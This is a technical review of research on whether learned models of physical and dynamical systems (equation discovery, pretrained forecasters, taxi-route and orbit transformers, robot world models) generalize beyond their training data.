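For eight of the 14 spatial equations, no method recovered the full equation, even from clean data. One of the eight describes a steel plate heated by a laser beam moving across it. The general-purpose methods received the temperature and its spatial derivatives but not the laser's position, so they could not express where the heat came from. Every method that finished had a normalized error of about 1, the same as predicting no change.

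A low error doesn't guarantee a correct equation either. Genetic programming had errors of about 0.001 for a liquid flowing through a channel, but Ziaei Bideh and colleagues report that its equations don't capture the true dynamics. The test data came from the last fifth of the same run, where a wrong equation can still predict well.

### Generators and bacteria

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed variables in *LLM-DMD*. They simulated ten generators in a standard test grid, trained models on the aftermath of a short circuit at one location, and tested them on a short circuit at another. Each generator's true model has five states, including the rotor's angle and speed, and depends on other quantities such as currents and mechanical power.

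The table gives the average percentage error and R², which compares a model's squared error with that of always predicting the mean. R² is 1 for a perfect model and negative for a model that does worse than always predicting the mean.

| Method | Percentage error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy, right variables and terms | 4.72% | 0.59 |
| SINDy, unnecessary squares and products added | 15.85% | −2.57 |
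| SINDy, some variables removed | 17.73% | −6.43 |
| LLM-DMD | 0.22% | 0.97 |

The larger library still contained every correct term, so a fit can fail even with the right terms available if it also selects wrong ones. The training data had 1% noise, which makes such mistakes more likely. Removing variables hurt the results more than enlarging the library did.

LLM-DMD works much like G-Sim, but if progress stalls, it can also add a variable proposed by its language model. For one generator, the score (the negative squared error) stalled near −1.5 when the equations used only the five states. Adding mechanical power and excitation voltage raised it to −1.2, and adding the currents and electrical power brought it close to zero.

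This is a sensible way to look for missing variables, but the simulator could supply any variable the language model requested, while a real power station may have no sensor for it. Generator equations are also in textbooks, so the model may have memorized which variables to request.

A variable can help even when it adds no information. Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, looked for three equations that describe how bacteria adapt to new nutrients. Genetic programming found all three from clean data when the bacteria's growth rate was among the inputs, but only one when it was not. Yet the growth rate is a fixed function of two of the recorded quantities, φ and ψ:

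growth rate = 10.04 × φψ/(ψ + k)

In the data, ψ averaged about eight times the constant k, so the fraction ψ/(ψ + k) stayed close to 1, which left little evidence of k. Measurements at much lower ψ would have revealed k, and a formula without k would fail under those conditions.

With 5% noise, the method found only one of the three equations, even when it was given the growth rate. Ioannou and colleagues then trained a neural ODE on a tenth of the noisy data and ran the search on the network's smoother output. This time the search recovered two equations. In the third, it dropped a small term and lowered the constant to compensate. The simplified equation works while the missing term stays near its average, but not if new conditions make that term large.

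### A good fit can't choose the library

Near zero, the sine function is almost identical to the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) trained models on data from either a sine or a polynomial that closely approximates it between −π and π, then tested them from π to 3π. The two functions never differ by more than 0.007 in the training range, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is nearly 800. SINDy fit the sine perfectly in the training range whether its library contained sin x and cos x or powers of x. In the test range, it had no measurable error with sin x and cos x, but its error exceeded 9,999% with powers of x. When the data came from the polynomial, the powers of x gave a perfect forecast.

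The researchers also prove a limit on what noisy data can settle. Suppose two laws differ by ε on average (as a root mean square) within the training range, and someone takes n readings with noise of standard deviation σ. Then no test can be right under both laws with a probability above

Φ(√n × ε/(2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 0.002 and σ is 0.1, then 100 readings give a limit of 54%, barely better than a coin toss. It would take 40,000 readings to raise the limit to 98%.

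Across four experiments, including chemical reactions and exoplanet orbits, SINDy's residual outside the training range was at most 0.012 with the right transformation of the inputs and between about 0.04 and 670,000 with wrong ones. The residual is useful for diagnosing a wrong transformation afterwards, but computing it requires data from outside the training range.

A small amount of such data can help a lot. In 300 trials with the sine, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four sets of input features. They chose sines and cosines in 81% of trials when they used cross-validation, which holds out parts of the training range, and in every trial when they held out a narrow strip just beyond that range. In a related experiment, features with a frequency 10% too low fit the training range slightly better than the correct ones, but their error outside it was about 30 times higher.

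A model that has the right terms must also use them correctly. For two reacting chemicals, a linear fit to the correct terms had no error outside the training range. A neural network given the same terms had an error of 16.9%, not much better than the 24.4% error of a network given the raw concentrations.

### Adding a network to the formula

If no library of candidate terms covers the whole system, a hybrid model can add a neural network to the formula, but the network may then fit effects that the formula should capture. One common version of sparse fitting encourages this because it penalizes large coefficients, which makes them too small and leaves the network to fit the difference.

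*OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) works through a case in which the true law is the sum of two library terms, each with a coefficient of 1. With a penalty of 0.2 on the coefficients and 1 on the network's output, the fitted coefficients are 0.8. The network supplies another 0.1 of each term, leaving an error of 0.1. Inside the training range, the prediction is the same whether the formula or the network supplies a given share of a term. Outside it, the formula's share still follows the true term, but the network's share is unconstrained.

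OrthoReg multiplies the network's output by each library term, averages the product over the training data, and penalizes the square of the result. This pushes the network to model effects that the library can't express.

The main test was a damped pendulum with three extra forces that the library lacked. In the hardest test outside the training conditions, OrthoReg's error in the predicted rates of change was several hundred times smaller than that of a hybrid that only penalized the size of the network's output. Under familiar conditions, however, its error in predicted paths was 12 times the hybrid's. The formula alone did worst in the hardest test, which shows that a wrong formula can extrapolate worse than no formula. Its error was about 36 times that of a purely neural model.

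OrthoReg's success with rates of change did not extend to whole paths. In another test outside the training conditions, its predicted paths had a normalized error of 1.01, compared with 1.02 and 1.07 for the other two methods. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Its gains also shrank under heavy noise.

### One valley and the next

The Duffing oscillator, which Göring and colleagues used to test whether models can learn about a basin they have no data from, behaves like a ball that rolls with friction in a landscape with two valleys. With x as position and y as velocity, their version is

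x' = y

y' = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

The ball comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16, depending on its starting position and speed. A path that starts in one basin never enters the other.

Because of this separation, data from the right-hand basin can't determine the forces in the left-hand one without further assumptions. Changing the true law only at states inside the left basin, for example by adding a small dip that traps the ball, leaves every path in the right basin unchanged. The dip's depth and position can vary, so infinitely many laws fit the data equally well.

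A fixed library removes this freedom because its terms are the same functions everywhere. If the law is a sum of y, x and x³ with unknown coefficients, changing the left valley requires changing a coefficient, which would also change the right valley.

The data then determine the coefficients if the only combination of library terms that equals zero at every point on the path is the one with all coefficients zero. If two different sets of coefficients both fit the path, subtracting one formula from the other would give a second combination that equals zero there, with at least one nonzero coefficient.

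The spring from the start of this section can violate the condition. Its path satisfies x² + v² = 1, so with 1, x² and v² in the library, the law x' = v + c(x² + v² − 1) fits perfectly for any c, though SINDy will usually set c to zero because it favors laws with few terms. A recording of a ball that has already come to rest is even less informative, since it contains only one distinct state. Göring and colleagues test for this problem by averaging the product of every pair of library terms along the path and checking whether the resulting matrix maps any nonzero vector to zero.

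If the library lacks the cubic term, an equation that works near one resting point can fail at the other. The best straight-line approximation near the right-hand resting point is y' = −0.5y − 2(x − 3.16), which works well for small movements there. At the left-hand resting point, where the true acceleration is zero, it predicts an acceleration of 12.6 to the right. Thresholding can cause the same failure even if the library includes the cubic term. A threshold of 0.2 would delete the term because its coefficient is only 0.1, although at the resting points the cubic term is as large as the linear term.

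The black-box models that failed on the second basin were a recurrent network, a neural ODE and a reservoir computer (a fixed random network with trainable output weights). Göring and colleagues studied why the recurrent network failed even though it could represent both basins. With the usual small starting weights, it begins with a single resting point. Larger starting weights can give it several attractors but make it almost impossible to train. The researchers also examined networks that had already learned both basins. When they removed the second basin's data, the number of directions in which the weights could change with almost no effect on the training error rose from about 182 to 311. Training can move the weights along these directions and cause the network to lose the second basin.

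In a similar test, Richter and Kilbertus trained their three methods on one Duffing basin. OrthoReg had the lowest error on the other basin, but its normalized error of 4.9 was still worse than predicting zero. It only partially recovered the correct terms, so it didn't meet the condition that makes SINDy succeed.

A starting point outside the training range can still lead to dynamics that the training data covers. Ioannou and colleagues trained a neural ODE on a limited range of starting angles and speeds for a pole on a cart. It also predicted well from some starting points outside that range, mostly ones that the training runs had passed through later on.

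### Pretraining on many systems

Like a library, pretraining can steer a model toward certain laws, but less explicitly. A pretrained model learns from many systems, then forecasts a new one from a short recording, called the context, without further training.

*Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) trained a model on 20,000 simulated chaotic systems found with an evolutionary algorithm. The model forecast chaotic systems that were not in its training data, as well as real experimental recordings. It could also predict partial differential equations, although it had trained only on ordinary differential equations.

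*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduces DynaMix, a model with 0.1% as many parameters as general forecasting models such as Chronos. DynaMix reproduced the long-run behavior of new systems where those models failed. It also beat them on the long-term statistics of real series such as traffic and weather, which were not in its training data.

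The choice of training systems seems to matter. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues compared two similar transformers that generate equations. The one trained on general formulas recovered none of the 63 ordinary differential equations, even from clean data. The other, trained on dynamical systems, recovered some, but its performance deteriorated quickly once noise reached 10%.

Pretrained models may only be copying from the context. *Context parroting* (2025) builds on the observation that Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems this way, and uses copying as a simple baseline. The method finds the earlier stretch of the context most similar to the last few values and repeats what came next. This is a nearest-neighbor search in delay coordinates, so it can work well without the equations if the system keeps returning to similar states. But it can't predict a value that never occurred in the context.

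Success on a new system is therefore weak evidence about new regimes, because in the usual test the context comes from the regime that the model must forecast. If the model had to forecast the left-hand Duffing valley from a recording of the right-hand one, it would have nothing to copy. Pretraining could still help by making some laws more plausible than others, but the recording couldn't show whether the model's guess was right.

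The sine experiment shows both the benefit and the risk of such expectations. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9%, compared with 155.9% for a network trained from scratch. But when Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM data from the polynomial, it also predicted a sine, and its error against the true polynomial was 99.8%.

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) tested a model on regimes absent from its training data. They trained it on several versions of the same system, which differed in a control parameter such as the strength of heating. Each version had its own learned number, which adjusted the model's shared weights. To reach a new regime, they extended the trend in these numbers beyond the training range.

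Earlier models of this kind let the number affect every weight, while a real control parameter usually affects only a few terms. The extra connections cause little error within the training range, but the error grows as the number moves beyond it. Trede and colleagues penalized these connections and trained a neural ODE on versions of the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, that settle at one of two resting points. The model reproduced the chaos that sets in under stronger heating, whereas a model without the penalty failed at the transition.

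They also gave each version two numbers, one for the weights that control how fast nearby paths converge or separate and another for the weights that only shift the pattern. A single number can't adjust both sets of weights if they need to change at different rates. In the Lorenz system, the control parameter enters the equations linearly, but the distance of the resting points from the center grows roughly as its square root. With separate numbers, models trained only on versions of a chemical oscillator that come to rest predicted both the onset of oscillations and their later disappearance.

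The method assumes that the parameter enters the equations in a simple way. Extending the learned numbers beyond the training range also requires choosing a formula for their trend, such as a straight line or a square root, based only on values inside that range. Two formulas can agree inside the range and diverge outside it, as the sine and the polynomial do.

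## Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A model that fails in unfamiliar conditions may never have learned how the system works, or it may have learned the right rules and failed to apply them. These two problems call for different fixes. Researchers have debated which explanation fits two models, one trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and the other on the orbits of planets.

Both arguments mix up three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the model represents the map or the law, meaning that someone can read it from the numbers inside the model. The second is that the model uses the map or law, so that changing those numbers changes the predictions to match. The third is that the model uses it reliably outside the support of its training data.

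### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, then a list of moves such as north or southwest, then an end-of-ride marker. The origin and the moves determine the taxi's position, so nothing is hidden or random, but the model has to keep track of that position.

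One model learned from shortest routes, one from "noisy" shortest routes (those that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths), and one from random walks. Each model's top choice for the next move was legal, meaning that a street led that way, in nearly 100% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show that legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board. Two different positions can allow the same next hundred moves before the difference between them affects which moves are legal.

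The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. The compression test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination ahead. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the model should accept the same ones. It accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A companion test checks whether the model tells different intersections apart. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's move with another legal move, either a random one or the one the model ranked lowest. The table gives the compression score, where 1 is perfect, and the share of valid routes.

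| Training routes | Compression | No detours | Random detours at 10% of moves | Random detours at 75% | Lowest-ranked detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they altered random moves in correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent. But the comparison rules out only errors scattered at random. A model with a good map could still produce routes that imply a bad one if it lost track of its position in particular circumstances.

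### A map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that this is roughly what happens. They examined the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT. Each of its 48 layers produces a list of 1,600 numbers after each move. They averaged these lists over many visits to the same intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. The result is a direction in 1,600-dimensional space that represents that intersection.

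Probing means trying to read information from a model's internal numbers. This probe compares the current list of numbers with the average list for each intersection and picks the closest match. At the best layer, it picked the right intersection 99.7% of the time on rides not used to compute the averages. Another set of probes could read the streets. Given a move, these probes identified the intersection it would lead to 89% of the time, even from intersections that the researchers had left out of the probes' training.

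Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model's moves depend on it, so Beckmann and colleagues also edited the numbers. They took a taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its intersection, and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position. It did so in 8% of trials when the researchers used random intersections' directions, and never without the edit. The model's moves therefore depend on this record of where the taxi is.

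The model also represents the bearing of the destination with a pair of internal directions. After these were removed, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, so following the streets and heading the right way depend on partly separate mechanisms.

### How a weak signal becomes an illegal move

TaxiGPT represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among these directions lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions can't all be perpendicular to each other, just as three arrows on a flat page can't be, so activating one intersection partly activates others. Storing many features as overlapping directions in few dimensions is called superposition.

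Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength w, and c is the cosine of the angle between its direction and a wrong intersection's direction (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular). Without noise, the true intersection scores w and the wrong one cw. The wrong one wins if noise favors it by more than

w(1 − c)

The average cosine between an intersection and its nearest neighbor in this space is 0.67. Noise has to favor the neighbor by 119 when the signal is 360, which is typical of slips the model recovers from, but by only 56 when the signal is 171, which is typical of the worst failures.

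Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. When the model confuses two such intersections, the move it picks is legal at both, and it can then recover the correct position from its record of recent positions. When the signal is weaker, the model can confuse the current intersection with a less similar one and pick a move that may not be legal where the taxi is.

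Weak signals are common on the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map. The origin and destination were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. In a rerun of this stress test, 8.5% of rides left the street graph by attempting a street that doesn't exist. Of these departures, 57.4% happened when a ride had already lasted at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, although such states made up only 5.4% of those in the test. Each move in these states was about 24 times as likely to leave the graph as a move elsewhere. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides meet both conditions, so this combination is a gap like the hot, dry days missing from a weather record.

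Distance from the destination seems to weaken the signal directly. When the researchers changed only the destination in the model's input, from a near one to a far one, the signal fell in 87% of cases.

Several edits made illegal moves less likely. In rides where the signal had nearly collapsed, restoring it cut the probability of an illegal move by 75%. In rides where the right intersection still scored highest but others interfered, removing the interference cut that probability by 90%. Beckmann and colleagues then added the correct intersection's direction after every move. This raised the share of stress rides that stayed on the graph from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in their run of the lowest-ranked detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691.

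This is good evidence about the cause, but the edit isn't a usable repair because it supplies the taxi's true position from outside the model. More than a quarter of the detour rides also still fail, so either the edit is too weak to overcome the noise or something besides lost position contributes. Training on long rides to distant destinations would be more practical, which Beckmann and colleagues suggest but didn't try.

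They also reinterpret the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed, the model had the right intersection at the end of both routes. The errors came later, during the long continuations. Moving only the destination farther away, with the two routes fixed, lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. A high score can also mislead, because a model can give the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in its training, another model scored 0.404 although only 1.8% of its stress rides stayed on the streets.

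The test still measures a real fault, since the predictions depend on the route when they should depend only on the place. But it can't show whether the fault is in the map.

### The models without a good map

Most of this analysis concerns the model trained on random walks. The other two have a working compass but look much more like what Vafa and colleagues described. With the same method of averages, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the noisy one, compared with 99.6% in TaxiGPT. In both models, more than a quarter of the stress rides left the graph, and almost none survived the detour test.

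Efficient routes contain few examples of a taxi that has gone the wrong way, which is the situation a detour creates. This probably matters more than the amount of training data, which was about 8.4 billion tokens for the noisy model, counting repeats, and 4.7 billion for TaxiGPT.

Even these models may represent more than can be read from the averages. A trained linear probe recovered the position from the shortest-route model with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for the averages. Although the probe was more accurate, edits along its directions produced the right turn in only about 20% of trials, a lower rate than edits based on the averages.

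Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found the same mismatch in controlled experiments. They trained identical transformers on the board game Othello and on simplified versions of it. Probes read the board well in every version, but each simplification of the rules made edits less successful. In a second world, where two discs move past a fan of light rays, edits along the probes' directions failed unless the researchers divided the discs' positions into categories. The researchers could control the predictions by using a separate network to translate the discs' true positions directly into the model's internal numbers. So a failed edit may only mean that the researchers used the wrong editing method.

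A model can also have a good map and use it unreliably. Beckmann and colleagues compared TaxiGPT with two much smaller models from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), also trained on random walks. One of the smaller models learned to predict its own next internal vector as well as the next move. All three models represented nearly every intersection, but under stress TaxiGPT ranked the wrong intersection highest in 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% and 0.24% for the smaller models. The smaller models also trained for six passes through the data instead of one, which may explain part of the difference. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that another training objective raises the compression score on the Manhattan benchmark, but the increase could come from either a better map or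 fewer errors in tracking position.

### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned something like Newton's law.

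They simulated 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and trained a model with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. The model received the positions of the star and planets at intervals of either a week or six months, and predicted the next position. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The model's predictions for new solar systems were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999.

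In their main test, the inductive-bias probe, Vafa and colleagues gave the model a little training on a new task and checked its predictions for inputs outside the training examples, without looking inside the model. The true state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the answer was a simple function of this state. After training on each task, a model that generalizes from the state should give similar answers for similar states. They compared the orbit model with an "oracle" that received the true state as input. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

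They also trained the model to predict the strength of gravity, then searched for formulas that matched its predictions. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's and r the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions every time.

The five formulas don't show that the model contains five laws. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), is practically a constant because the simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The search probably found little pattern in the model's poor predictions and returned whatever fit best.

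Missing information can't be the whole explanation for the wrong formula. A planet's mass, m₁, has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so nobody can work out m₁ from a record of positions, or calculate the force without it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be worked out from the motion. The recovered formula was again wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance.

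### What carried over to new tasks

Vafa and colleagues also ran the inductive-bias probe on Othello. Models trained on game records chose legal moves almost every time, but in new tasks they tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. TaxiGPT groups its intersections in a similar way while keeping them distinct, so this tendency alone doesn't mean the state is missing.

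The transfer results are more favorable to the models than the study's conclusions suggest. A transformer trained from scratch to identify which player has more pieces on the board was right 75% of the time. One that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, although its earlier training had not included that question. Pretraining also improved results on two other questions about the board. Yet on the inductive-bias probe, the same pretraining left one of the transformer's two scores unchanged and lowered the other. Across the five architectures, better probe scores did go with better transfer, but a model with a poor score can evidently still have learned something useful for other tasks.

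### Two replies about gravity

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the model's weights unchanged and fitted only a linear probe, a fixed weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for a fully retrained model. A linear probe on the raw positions had a correlation of only 0.45, so the model must have done much of the calculation.

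They trace the damage to the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. Training on such narrow data weakened the model's record of speed and distance, which the force depends on. This may well explain the poor force predictions that Vafa and colleagues got after retraining on our own solar system. It doesn't obviously explain the five formulas, because for those Vafa's team retrained the model on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

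The retraining can also err in the other direction. When Internò and colleagues retrained a model that predicted supernova explosions badly, the error in estimating the energy fell from 140% to 18%, evidently because the model learned the answer during the test.

So the orbit model does seem to represent the force, at least roughly, though the probe's average error was still 24.5% and the formula fitted to its readings contained a 1/r² term plus a remainder. Internò and colleagues didn't edit the force inside the model to see whether the predicted path would change to match, so their result doesn't show whether the model uses it. The original finding still matters for adapting such a model to a new task, because if a little retraining erases the force, the new task can't benefit from it.

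Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the 7,000 bins. The model starts with no information about which bins are close together and has to learn this from data. In the released orbit model, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They call this fatal for a law that depends on distance. That seems too strong, since Internò and colleagues could read the force from a deeper layer, but the poorly learned distances could explain the lack of precision.

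Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on simpler data, with ordinary numbers instead of bins. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the model would learn to cope with its own errors in a rollout. What the model represented depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions give a location and a velocity, which are enough to predict the planet's next position with Newton's law when the star's mass is known.

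The model that represented ellipses made better forecasts than the force-based one, because a long history averages out noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better in radically new conditions, but they didn't test this. It would fail under at least one such change, a heavier star. All the training orbits had the same star mass, and the model sees only two positions, but detecting the stronger pull requires a third.

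The training data also have to include cases where the candidate laws predict different motion. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If both pull equally hard at a distance of 1, an object can follow the same circle at the same speed under either, so a recording of that orbit can't show which law produced it. The motion differs if the object is released from rest at a distance of 2, where gravity accelerates it at a quarter of the rate at distance 1 and the spring at twice that rate. The orbit model's training data didn't have this weakness, because they included elongated orbits of many sizes.

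### Building the law into the forecast

If a model represents physics without using it well, training can try to make it use that physics better. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on planetary motion and had them also predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The additional task improved long forecasts, even though the part of the model that predicted angular momentum was switched off during forecasting.

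For pendulums and springs seen in images, they went further and used a learned equation of motion to produce each new state. In 20-second rollouts of a simple pendulum, the typical error in the angle fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But Christou and colleagues also found that a model's estimates of a physical quantity, or of acceleration at one moment, can improve without its rollouts improving. Similarly, high latent rollout consistency didn't ensure that a model could balance a pole.

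## Robots that plan with a learned model

A robot that plans with a learned model uses it to predict the results of thousands of possible actions, compares them, and carries out only the most promising ones. Unlike a forecaster, who tries to predict what will happen, the robot therefore needs predictions about things that mostly won't happen.

### Why planners find a model's mistakes

One common planner is the cross-entropy method. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions, rolls each one out in the model, and keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal. The planner then draws 300 new sequences that resemble those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The robot carries out the average of the last group, all 25 actions, before it plans again.

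Suppose a robot is choosing among 300 plans, all of which would actually leave its hand 50 centimeters from its goal. If the model's predictions of that distance have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 centimeters, the shortest predicted distance will be about 36 centimeters. Now suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 centimeter for the half of the plans that resemble the training data and 10 centimeters for the other half. The planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan, and on average that plan will end 26 centimeters farther from the goal than predicted. Further rounds of search can make this worse, because they search near the plans that the model has already overrated.

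*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation as an inversion of values, in which the model ranks one course of action above another that is really better. An agent that learns only inside the model doesn't discover such mistakes, as it eventually would through trial and error in the real world.

More searching can therefore produce a worse plan. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often a planner's final plan failed on problems it had solved at some round of its search. The reported failure rates ranged from 7% to 52%. Clipping the actions to a limited range lowered the rates to between 1% and 37%, so extreme actions caused only some of the failures. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model on them, which adds data from the regions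 the planner visits.

### How a model can ignore its actions

Expert demonstrations can cause a more specific fault. Suppose a robot moves along a track with a block at position 0. Its position is x, and each action u moves it one step to the right (+1) or left (−1). The training data come from an expert who starts up to five steps away on either side and always heads for the block. Two rules fit these data perfectly:

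next x = x + u

next x = x − sign(x)

Here sign(x) is 1 to the right of the block, −1 to the left and 0 at the block. The first rule is true. The second ignores the action and predicts what the expert would have done. If the robot starts at 2 and takes three steps right, it ends at 5, but the second rule predicts that it will go to the block and stay there. A planner trying to avoid the block would get the same prediction for every plan and have no basis for choosing.

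Nam and colleagues give the general argument. If T is the true transition and the expert takes action π(z) in state z, then the rule

prediction(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

has no error on the expert's recordings, whatever the system, although the action a has no effect on it.

A few mistakes by the expert help the model learn the effect of actions, but not much. If the expert steps the wrong way 2% of the time, the best prediction from x = 5 that ignores the action is 4.04, with a mean squared error of 0.08. Using the action would reduce the error to zero, so training favors the true rule, but the gain may be small compared with the other errors in predicting an image.

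Nam and colleagues looked for this fault in LeWM, one of the models from the pole-balancing tests, by replacing the recorded action with nine alternatives and measuring how much the model's internal representations changed. The representations changed less where the expert nearly always did the same thing, such as near the passage between two rooms. This fits the argument, but the researchers note that a weaker response isn't necessarily a wrong prediction.

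### Familiar parts, unfamiliar combinations

Ignoring the block's own position, the ten positions on the track and two possible actions make 20 combinations. The expert's data include every position and both actions, but only ten of the combinations. Nam and colleagues call such missing combinations of familiar values the combinatorial gap.

The main example is Push-T, a standard task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The expert moves the robot toward the block when the two are far apart. In a new task, Avoid-T, the robot has to reach a corner without touching the block. The robot's positions, the block's positions and the individual movements are familiar, but moving away from the block is rare in the training data.

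The benchmark has eight such variants of four base tasks. For each variant, the researchers checked every relevant factor, such as the robot's position or the block's angle, in three ways:

- At least 99% of the test values had to be within the range of the training values. (They skipped this check for angles that wrap around.)
- At least 95% had to be no farther from the training average than 99% of the training values are, by a distance that allows for spread and correlation.
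- At least 95% had to fall where the estimated density of training values was above a low threshold, one that 99% of the training values themselves exceed.

All the variants passed. A separate estimate measured how rare each complete combination of state and action was in the training data. That estimate is rougher because it has to cover 33 dimensions for one task.

A variant can pass the checks and still involve physics that is missing from the training data. In Cube-Diagonal, a gripper holds a cube by opposite edges instead of by its parallel faces. The training data covers both the gripper's angle and the cube's angle, but not the kind of contact they produce together.

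### Supplying the true state

The researchers trained five models on images. LeWM, Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) and DINO-WM predict latent vectors, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. Three other predictors received the true state, such as the positions and angles of the objects, so they didn't have to extract it from pixels. All eight trained only on the base tasks. The table gives planning success rates from the study's appendix. The last column shows the range across the three true-state predictors.

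| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom (base)** | 89% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 76% | 99–100% |
| TR-Route, no contact | 81% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 62% | 100% |
| **Push-T (base)** | 85% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 5% | 89–93% |
| Avoid-T, no contact | 27% | 85% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |
| Stack-T, contact | 46% | 32% | 41% | 19% | 4% | 54–71% |
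| Push-T Antigoal, contact | 57% | 51% | 42% | 14% | 5% | 76–81% |
| **Insert-Peg (base)** | 27% | 70% | 35% | 63% | 2% | 71–74% |
| Avoid-Peg, no contact | 28% | 74% | 37% | 69% | 35% | 81–92% |
| Extract-Peg, contact | 6% | 24% | 11% | 19% | 9% | 17–25% |
| **Cube (base)** | 31% | 73% | 60% | 31% | 11% | 21–30% |
| Cube-Hop, no contact | 7% | 75% | 89% | 49% | 6% | 58–95% |
| Cube-Diagonal, contact | 27% | 52% | 55% | 35% | 7% | 11–19% |

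With the true state, success was at least as high on the contact-free variants as on the base tasks, but it was always lower on the contact-rich variants.

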